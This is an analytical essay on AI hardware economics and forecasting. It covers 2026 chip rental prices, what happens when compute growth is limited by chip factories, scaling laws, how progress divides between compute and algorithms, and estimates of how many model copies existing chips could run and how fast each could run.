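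Cloud companies already had the staff and contracts to rent out chips, but SpaceX's decision means that AI developers can rent even a competitor's data centre. These deals did not reduce the amount of hardware outside the leading developers, because the chips moved from one leading developer to another.

### Rental prices as a test of idle capacity

If many AI chips stood idle, their owners would compete to rent them out and rental prices would fall. Epoch AI reported in May that prices had instead risen by about 30% in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips available without a long contract had sold out, and customers who had them were keeping them.

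Prices kept rising after that. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rental prices rose by 35% for H100s, 120% for B200s and 160% for H200s between January and late October 2026. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. This is strong evidence of a shortage, because old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive.

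The exact rental price depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Google's deal with SpaceX works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour if the GPUs are Blackwells. Part of the difference reflects the Blackwell's better memory, but the higher price also suggests that developers must pay a premium for a large block of chips in one place.

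High rental prices don't prove that every chip is busy. A company may keep rented chips idle because it fears it could not get them back, and Epoch AI counts such chips as used. Expensive memory has also made new chips cost more, which may have pushed up the rent on old ones. But little hardware seems to have been both idle and available, so to get more of the existing chips, developers mostly have to outbid companies that already use them for other work.

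### What happens when the headroom runs out

Once the leading developers use nearly all the AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock. At the rates used above, its growth would slow from 4-fold a year (doubling every six months) to 2.6-fold (doubling every nine months). If chip output grows only 1.6- to 2.2-fold a year after 2027, as seems likely, the doubling time would eventually lengthen to between 11 and 18 months. Many people expect AI progress to slow as a result, since it has depended partly on rapid growth in compute.

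Greenblatt and Mallen, AI safety researchers at Redwood Research, draw a similar distinction between converting existing chip factories to AI and building new ones. When they wrote, AI used about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, so a few more doublings would use up most of it. TSMC is now close to that point, after which further growth depends on new factories.

Leading AI developers' compute grew about fourfold a year because AI took a rising share of the world's chip production and these developers took a rising share of AI chips. Past progress therefore does not show what happens when their compute can grow only as fast as new factories open. A reader who commented on the essay overlooked this growth in arguing that there is no reason to expect a slowdown, since hardware production has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved and the past rate of AI progress already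 reflects that.

This answer is convincing about compute, but it doesn't settle how much AI progress would slow. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to halt suddenly, because developers can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the shortage may slow progress but will not stop it, because new factories are under construction and better algorithms get more out of each chip. The largest training runs could keep growing for a while after growth in total compute slowed, if developers moved chips to them from experiments and inference.

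Higher spending could in principle prevent the slowdown. Epoch AI expected annual capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output and equivalent to 3% of US output. Quadrupling compute every year without any headroom would require this spending to more than double annually. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, spending would have to grow by a factor of

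4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1

Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of today's world output. Such growth would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow far faster than it does now.

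## How much does more hardware speed up AI progress?

Slower growth in compute would slow AI progress, but probably not in proportion. Roughly half of recent progress came from larger training runs, and the other half from better algorithms and data. If growth in compute halves after 2027, progress will probably slow by a fifth to a half, depending mainly on how much algorithmic progress itself relies on more compute.

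### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its *loss* measures how far off these predictions are. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 2.3 if the model gave it 10%.

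A scaling law predicts the loss from the compute used in training:

loss = L₀ + a × compute^(−b)

L₀ is the loss that no model can eliminate, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find a and b by training a series of small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured a b of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), while an influential 2022 DeepMind study found 0.154 with different data. At these values, ten times as much compute removes 19% or 30% of the avoidable loss, respectively, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 or 90 times as much compute. Returns diminish steeply, but the curve is so regular that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

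The law assumes that developers divide compute well between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, but they had experimented on small models and left some parameters out of their count. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a hundredfold increase in compute should go toward ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Developers who increase compute 4.5-fold a year therefore need about 2.1 times as much text every year, or a good substitute for it.

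### Why lower loss does not translate simply into ability

A language model's loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, most of which are easy to predict. A small improvement in loss may come from better predictions of the few tokens that decide whether a proof is correct, or from slightly better guesses about style. Training after the main run can also make a model far more useful without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

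Test scores add another complication. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how quickly scores rise around that point. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

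If s is 5, the same 0.39 units would raise a score from 2% to 12%, from 50% to 87%, or from 97% to 99.6%. The same underlying improvement would therefore produce a large gain on one benchmark and almost none on another.

Time horizons avoid part of this problem because they have no maximum score. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that if algorithms don't change, the horizon grows in proportion to compute^0.454. Doubling the horizon through compute alone would take 4.6 times as much compute, or about a year of growth at the recent rate. The actual horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so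 larger training runs explain a little over half of the trend.

### How fast training runs have grown

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Gundlach and colleagues use an older estimate of 4.1-fold a year, which covers notable models of all kinds. For the years up to 2025, 4.5-fold is a reasonable middle value.

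Much less is known about 2026. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times the estimate for GPT-4. If the record kept growing 5-fold a year, it would reach about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. At 16-bit precision and 35% utilisation, a run of that size would occupy 1.9 million H100s for 100 days. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s for all purposes at the end of 2025. A developer may have completed such a run without announcing it, but the trend may equally have slowed.

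Counts of large models are also uncertain. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. However, its count can include only announced models whose compute outsiders can estimate, and the leading developers now publish few of the details needed to do so.

The most capable models are also not always those with the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. It is also unclear which compute to count, because when a large model writes the practice material for a small one, the small model benefits from compute that its own total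 leaves out.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability as before. In most studies this includes better training data as well as better algorithms. They then combine the two sources of progress:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency tripled every year, a 22,000-fold gain in total. The paper assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly untrue. Parker Whitfill has argued that growth could be as much as nine times slower after correcting for this.

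Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two sources more directly. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same methods, so differences within a generation mostly reflect compute. They used three generations to estimate k in the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

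e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The leading models gained 0.55 units a year in total, so algorithms accounted for about 54% of the improvement. But the result depends heavily on which Llama generation k comes from. Llama 2 gives a yearly factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and their intervals together span 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports much faster gains. For each of a dozen capability levels, MIRI found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how quickly the compute required fell between 2023 and 2025. The median drop was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, but single levels ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval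 of 2 to 200.

A critic who commented on MIRI's post suspected that the result was due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic accepted this but pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests and to use extra compute when answering.

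A bigger problem for forecasting progress at the frontier is that MIRI measured how little compute developers need to catch up. A follower knows that a capability is possible and can often learn from the leader's outputs. The leader has no better model to learn from, so it would advance more slowly with the same hardware.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives the author's own best guess, 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The last column of the table shows how much of recent progress each central estimate would attribute to compute, if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year:

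| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | What it covers | Share of progress due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× (as later revised) | Main training run, 2012–2023 | 58% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9–37× | METR's time horizons | 55% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Leading models on 38 benchmarks | 46% |
| Epoch AI's review | 10× | 2–50× | All stages of training | 40% |
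| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | Catching up with earlier models | 33% |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes an even split, which is a fair reading of the table. But the estimates support each other less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several well-known figures of 3- to 4-fold a year agree by coincidence, because some measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one.

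### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, the standard design before 2017. They found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

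Extending both curves to the large runs of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives an advantage of 352-fold for early transformers over LSTMs. The switch from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's adds 3.7-fold, and all the other improvements they studied add 2.6-fold:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Algorithmic progress has reduced the compute needed for large training runs about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction comes from two changes whose benefits increase with compute. In small runs, the same decade of research reduced the compute needed by less than 100-fold. Much of what earlier studies counted as algorithmic progress may therefore have resulted from growing compute, which let developers benefit more and more from a few old discoveries.

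*Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for such an effect and judged it negligible. But that study used existing models, in which compute and algorithms improved together, so their effects were hard to separate. Gundlach's controlled experiments are better evidence in principle, but they had to be small. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 extrapolates the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning transformers than on tuning LSTMs.

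*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless regards the case against the simple multiplication as conclusive. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Without that compute, even a much better algorithm would bring no progress until more hardware was available.

Gains from better data may depend less on scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combined public training recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest reduced it 3.7-fold. With both changes, efficiency improved about 15-fold in total, or 1.57-fold a year. This is much less than the 44-fold total that multiplying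 the two gains would give.

These gains could shrink in larger runs. A small model learns more from carefully selected text, but a large model can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave it too little to train on. Training recipes, however, could matter more at scale, since much research has gone into preventing large runs from breaking down.

More hardware also helps researchers find better algorithms. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer without enough compute for large experiments will waste effort on such ideas and overlook others that work only in large models. Algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on compute, though current evidence is not enough to determine how much.

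### What a slowdown in compute would do

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows by a factor of

4.5 × 3 = 13.5

If chip supply limits growth in compute to 2.1-fold, near the top of the range that seems likely after 2027, and algorithms keep their pace, the factor becomes 2.1 × 3 = 6.3. Capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, so the right comparison is

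ln(6.3) ÷ ln(13.5) = 1.84 ÷ 2.60 ≈ 0.71

If compute growth slows to half its pace while algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year, AI progress slows by 29%, so what used to take a year takes 17 months. If algorithms slow down in step with compute, their yearly gain falls to about 1.7-fold, and AI progress slows to half its pace.

| Algorithmic gain before the slowdown | Effect of slower compute on algorithms | Growth in effective compute before | After | Slowdown in progress |
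|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | None | 45× | 21× | 20% |
| 3× a year | None | 13.5× | 6.3× | 29% |
| 3× a year | Slow in step | 13.5× | 3.6× | 51% |

Whitfill and colleagues argue for the last row. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. New ideas get harder to find, so steady algorithmic progress requires steadily growing compute for experiments. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute for experiments and compute for training runs both grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

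One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In that forecast, a model that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks would take seven years longer than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

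The model holds only if horizons rise by a constant percentage for each percentage increase in compute. In two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how well the developers had balanced data and parameters. The curve seemed to flatten slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays become much longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

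The model's most doubtful assumption is that only compute limits algorithmic research. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, even though their numbers may keep growing when compute slows. With them included, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%. But AI systems that replaced human researchers could end the link between compute growth and horizon growth, a possibility the paper excludes from the start.

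Recent history also doesn't fit the model perfectly. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They attribute the faster progress mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Training compute did not start growing twice as fast, so a new method must have sped up progress without a matching increase in hardware. If compute grows 2.1-fold, progress is therefore more likely to slow by 30% to 40% than by half, though another discovery of this kind could hide the slowdown for a year or two.

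Training text may also become scarce. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a 2031 model will use 11 times as much compute in its main training run as a 2028 model, which is growth of about 2.2 times a year. By the post's estimate, the ideal amount of text would then be 15 times what is available, up from 4 times in 2028. In that case, more hardware would help less unless developers found good substitutes, such as text written by other models.

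### Why GPT-5 could use less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at coding and many other tasks, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute. This seems to contradict the idea that progress depends on larger training runs.

The explanation is how OpenAI divided its training between pre-training, which teaches a model to predict text, and post-training, which improves its behaviour and skills. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a post-training method in which a model learns from its own successful attempts at problems with checkable answers.

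Post-training had started so small that developers could increase it many times over at little cost. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques reduced the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training achieved as much as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training had before. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training supplied 18 months of improvement.

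OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments, practice problems and time than OpenAI had, while Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted for its roughly tenfold increase over GPT-4's pre-training compute. This suggests that larger runs still worked, although many people took GPT-4.5 as evidence that they had stopped working, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes its release as widely seen as disappointing. Extra reinforcement learning, however, improved models much more for the same compute.

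GPT-5 did not reduce OpenAI's need for hardware. The company's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The compute used in a model's final training run had become a poor measure of the compute needed to develop it.

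Developers also could not keep scaling up post-training for long without much more hardware. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in about eight months. Any further increase would then need as much new hardware as a larger pre-training run. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

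### How Chinese developers keep up with less hardware

Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, yet their best models have trailed American ones by months. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1. Smuggling does not explain this. Epoch AI cites an estimate of more than 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024, far too few to close the gap in computing power.

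A national share of 5% was still about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and pre-training Kimi K2 or an updated DeepSeek-R1 needed little of it. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, estimates that each took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could supply in ten days at 35% utilisation. The post estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much, but most leading American models were much smaller than GPT-4.5. If they used between one and three times GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they typically used 7 to 20 times as much as Kimi K2 or the updated DeepSeek-R1.

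The time needed to make up such a gap through efficiency alone is

years behind = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

If efficiency tripled each year, Chinese developers would trail by 21 to 33 months, compared with 8 to 12 months at MIRI's catch-up rate of 20-fold a year. Their actual lag fits the faster rate much better, so catching up must take considerably less compute than leading.

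Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is probably an important reason. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. A Chinese developer that distils an American model gets some of the benefit of American hardware without owning it. But distillation alone cannot advance the whole field, because somebody has to train the stronger model first.

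Distillation is only one reason Chinese companies catch up quickly. DeepSeek and others have also built efficient models that activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, and they can use methods that other developers publish or demonstrate. Rapid catch-up also happens outside China. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that it usually takes less than a year for new capabilities to reach open models that run on a personal computer.

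Benchmarks may make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are, since a developer with limited compute can focus on the skills that benchmarks test. Epoch AI expects this to exaggerate efficiency gains only somewhat, because models also improve on tasks outside the benchmarks. Scarce hardware probably hurts Chinese developers more in ways that benchmarks do not measure, such as running fewer experiments and serving fewer customers.

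### From new chips to new models

A reasonable estimate of the time from the sale of new chips to the release of a model trained on them is about a year, if the model needs a new pre-training run. Chips typically go into use one or two quarters after they are sold, and a large training run then takes several months, followed by post-training and safety tests. xAI switched on the first part of its Colossus data centre in the summer of 2024 and released Grok 3, which it had trained there, in February 2025. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

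Post-training can shorten the delay, because developers can use new chips to improve a model they have already pre-trained. New chips can also run existing models as soon as they are switched on. But Whitfill and colleagues assume no delay between new compute and new models, so their dates are probably somewhat early. If the supply of chips starts to slow in 2027, the effect on the largest training runs may not appear in released models until 2028 or later.

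A slowdown would also change how long developers train. A developer with a fixed release date can start early, or wait for better chips and methods and train for a shorter time. If effective computing power grows by a factor g each year and the developer cannot upgrade a run halfway through, the best length is

1 ÷ ln(g) years

If growth is 13.5-fold a year, this training run length is 4.6 months. It rises to 6.5 months with 6.3-fold growth and 9.3 months with 3.6-fold growth. Longer runs would let the largest models keep growing a little faster than the hardware for a while, but each model would take longer to train.

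## How many AI systems could today's hardware run, and how fast could each one run?

Even if growth in compute slows, existing chips could support a very large number of AI systems. If all the AI chips sold by September 2026 were used for one of the leading models, they could probably run tens of millions of copies at once, and each copy would write several times as fast as a person thinks. Adding chips increases the number of copies roughly in proportion but speeds up each copy much less.

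A copy here means one running session of a model, with its own task and text. Many copies can share the same chips and set of parameters in memory.

### From training a model to running copies of it

Running a model takes only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes:

inference compute in FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes three times as much. Hardware that trained a model on D tokens in T seconds could therefore run it at a rate of

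tokens per second ≈ 3 × D ÷ T

The size of the model drops out of this formula. A larger model needs more compute for every token, but the cluster that trained it in T seconds must have been more powerful by the same proportion. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

3 × (1.5 × 10¹³) ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.2 million tokens per second

If each copy handles 50 tokens a second, the training cluster can run about 100,000 copies.

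The calculation assumes that chips are as busy during inference as during training, but they are usually less busy. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes a utilisation of 5% to 30% for inference, compared with about 35% for a large training run. Using that range lowers the result to between 15,000 and 90,000 copies. But a developer's largest training run may use only about an eighth of its chips, so the whole company could run several times as many copies as the training cluster.

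The result also depends on how long training took. Meta built a cluster of about 24,000 H100s to train its Llama 3 models. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version when it serves many users together, so at 40 tokens a second per copy the cluster could run

24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies

This is 12 times the earlier result, mainly because the cluster was much larger than this model needed. At 35% utilisation, the cluster could train the model on 15 trillion tokens in about nine days.

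Those 1.2 million copies would have to work with short texts, though. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context in a KV cache, so that it does not have to reread the whole text to write each new token. The copies can share parameters, but each needs its own cache. At 8 bits, Llama 3's cache takes up about 0.16 megabytes per token. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, of which the parameters take 70. If 400 copies share the remaining 570 gigabytes, each has room for about 8,700 tokens. An agent that works on a large program may need 100,000 tokens, or 16 gigabytes, so only about 35 copies would fit. The whole cluster could run about 100,000 such agents instead of 1.2 million.

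Newer designs compress the cache. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, needs about a fifth as much cache per token as Llama 3, although it is 14 times as large.

The number of copies grows more slowly than training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. If training takes the same time, 3D/T rises tenfold, so the new cluster can run ten times as many copies of the larger model as the old one could run of the smaller model.

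### Estimates of the AI workforce

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. One digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches a person's eight-hour working day, on tasks that AI can do. The calculation starts with the number of tokens OpenAI could process. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for inference, which at realistic utilisation could perform 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token, so it needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token:

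10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 17 trillion tokens a day

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = 100 trillion tokens a day

ChatGPT's traffic suggested about 20 trillion a day, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so 19 trillion tokens equal the thinking of 80 million people. But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a token of human thought. In METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 million to 8 million for a working day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. The median of 7 million workers combines both approaches.

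The conversion based on METR's tasks is better because it compares finished work rather than just amounts of text, though it covers only software tasks. OpenAI has since grown. If it used half of its estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents for inference at the end of 2025, the same method would give about 13 million workers.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, bases its estimate on memory rather than arithmetic. In the scenario, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power in early 2027 to run AI researchers. That share is about 400,000 H100e, supplied by 4,000 very large inference chips that do not exist yet. The forecast assumes a model equivalent to one that uses 10 trillion parameters per token, and estimates that 300,000 copies could run at 230 tokens a second each. By the end of 2027, the estimate rises to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens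 a second each, because the company has more chips and has shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters.

The figure for early 2027 looks too high. By the inference rule, 300,000 copies at that speed would need

300,000 × 230 × 2 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second

The 400,000 H100e could perform about 8 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits, or perhaps 1.6 × 10²¹ at 4 bits. The forecast therefore implies almost 90% utilisation even at 4 bits. At a more realistic 30%, the same chips could run about 100,000 copies at that speed.

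For the world as a whole, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could write if they ran Kimi K2.6. There were about 3.4 million of these chips, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The answer depends heavily on how much the model has to read before it writes:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, worldwide | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
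|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million |

The last row is probably too low for AI agents because it assumes the model processes all 128,000 tokens afresh for every 1,000 it writes. An agent's context grows step by step, and SemiAnalysis notes that in a long session nearly all of the input can come from the cache.

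The most recent estimate is for the end of 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many chips companies could make and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. It bases the chip count on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because that memory limits chip production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

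These totals assume that every chip is used to run agents, and none to train models or recommend videos. In a separate revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the hardware serves paying customers, which would be enough for 7 million to 34 million agents. The totals also describe the stock of chips at the end of 2027. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will triple between September 2026 and that date, so the chips of September 2026 could run roughly 10 million to 50 million agents if they did nothing else.

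| Estimate | Hardware | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rule | Cluster that trained on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days | Any size | 15,000 to 90,000 copies at 50 tokens a second |
| Llama 3 cluster | 24,000 H100s | 70 billion parameters | 1.2 million copies with short texts, 100,000 with long ones |
| AI 2027 | 400,000 H100e in early 2027 | 10 trillion parameters | 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second |
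| Epoch AI on OpenAI | 480,000 H100e in 2025 | GPT-5 | 7 million workers on an eight-hour day |
| Li and Bye | AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 | Most capable models | 33 million to 171 million agents |

Better chips will keep raising these numbers, but probably more slowly. By Epoch AI's inference index, a GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as an H200. Nvidia's next chip, Vera Rubin, can serve only about 2.2 times as many as a GB300, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

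### Comparing chips with brains

Before language models, researchers had no tokens to count, so they estimated how many AI systems the world's hardware could run by dividing its total computing power by an estimate of the human brain's. The most widely used brain estimate comes from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating the whole brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, but that there was a small chance it would take more than 10²¹.

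The AI chips sold by September 2026 had a combined peak of about 8 × 10²² operations a second:

8 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁵ = 80 million brains

This equals 8 billion brains at the low end of Carlsmith's range (10¹³) and 800,000 at the high end (10¹⁷), before allowing for utilisation. By the same method, AI Impacts' estimate for all the world's computers in 2015 equals 200,000 to 1.5 million brains.

For OpenAI in 2025, the brain method gives far fewer workers than counting tokens does. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would run about 116,000 brains around the clock, or 350,000 workers on eight-hour days, while counting tokens gives 7 million digital workers. Epoch AI describes the gap as about 500-fold, but its figures give 60-fold, or 20-fold after adjusting for the length of the working day. The gap arises mainly because a copy of GPT-5 running at 50 tokens a second performs between 5 × 10¹² and 3 × 10¹³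 FLOP a second, which is 30 to 200 times less than Carlsmith's figure for a brain.

Neither method measures ability. The brain estimate gives the amount of hardware that might be enough with the right software, and the token estimates count output regardless of quality. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported testing six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A company running a million copies of such a model could still be unable to hand over a job that one copy cannot do, unless the job can be split into parts that a copy can do.

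### How fast one copy can run

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a copy has to write its tokens one after another. For every token, the chip must read the model's active parameters from memory. With only one copy running, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and it sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 100 billion active parameters at 8 bits each has to read 100 gigabytes per token. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, which limits it to about 33 tokens a second. It has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be split between at least two chips. If eight H100s each hold an eighth of the parameters and read them at the same time, the limit rises to about 270 tokens a second.

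Real systems are slower because the chips must exchange results at every layer before starting the next. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of the model Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs. The chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Each step also included a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds for communication and scheduling, which alone limits a copy to 200 steps a second, however many chips share the work.

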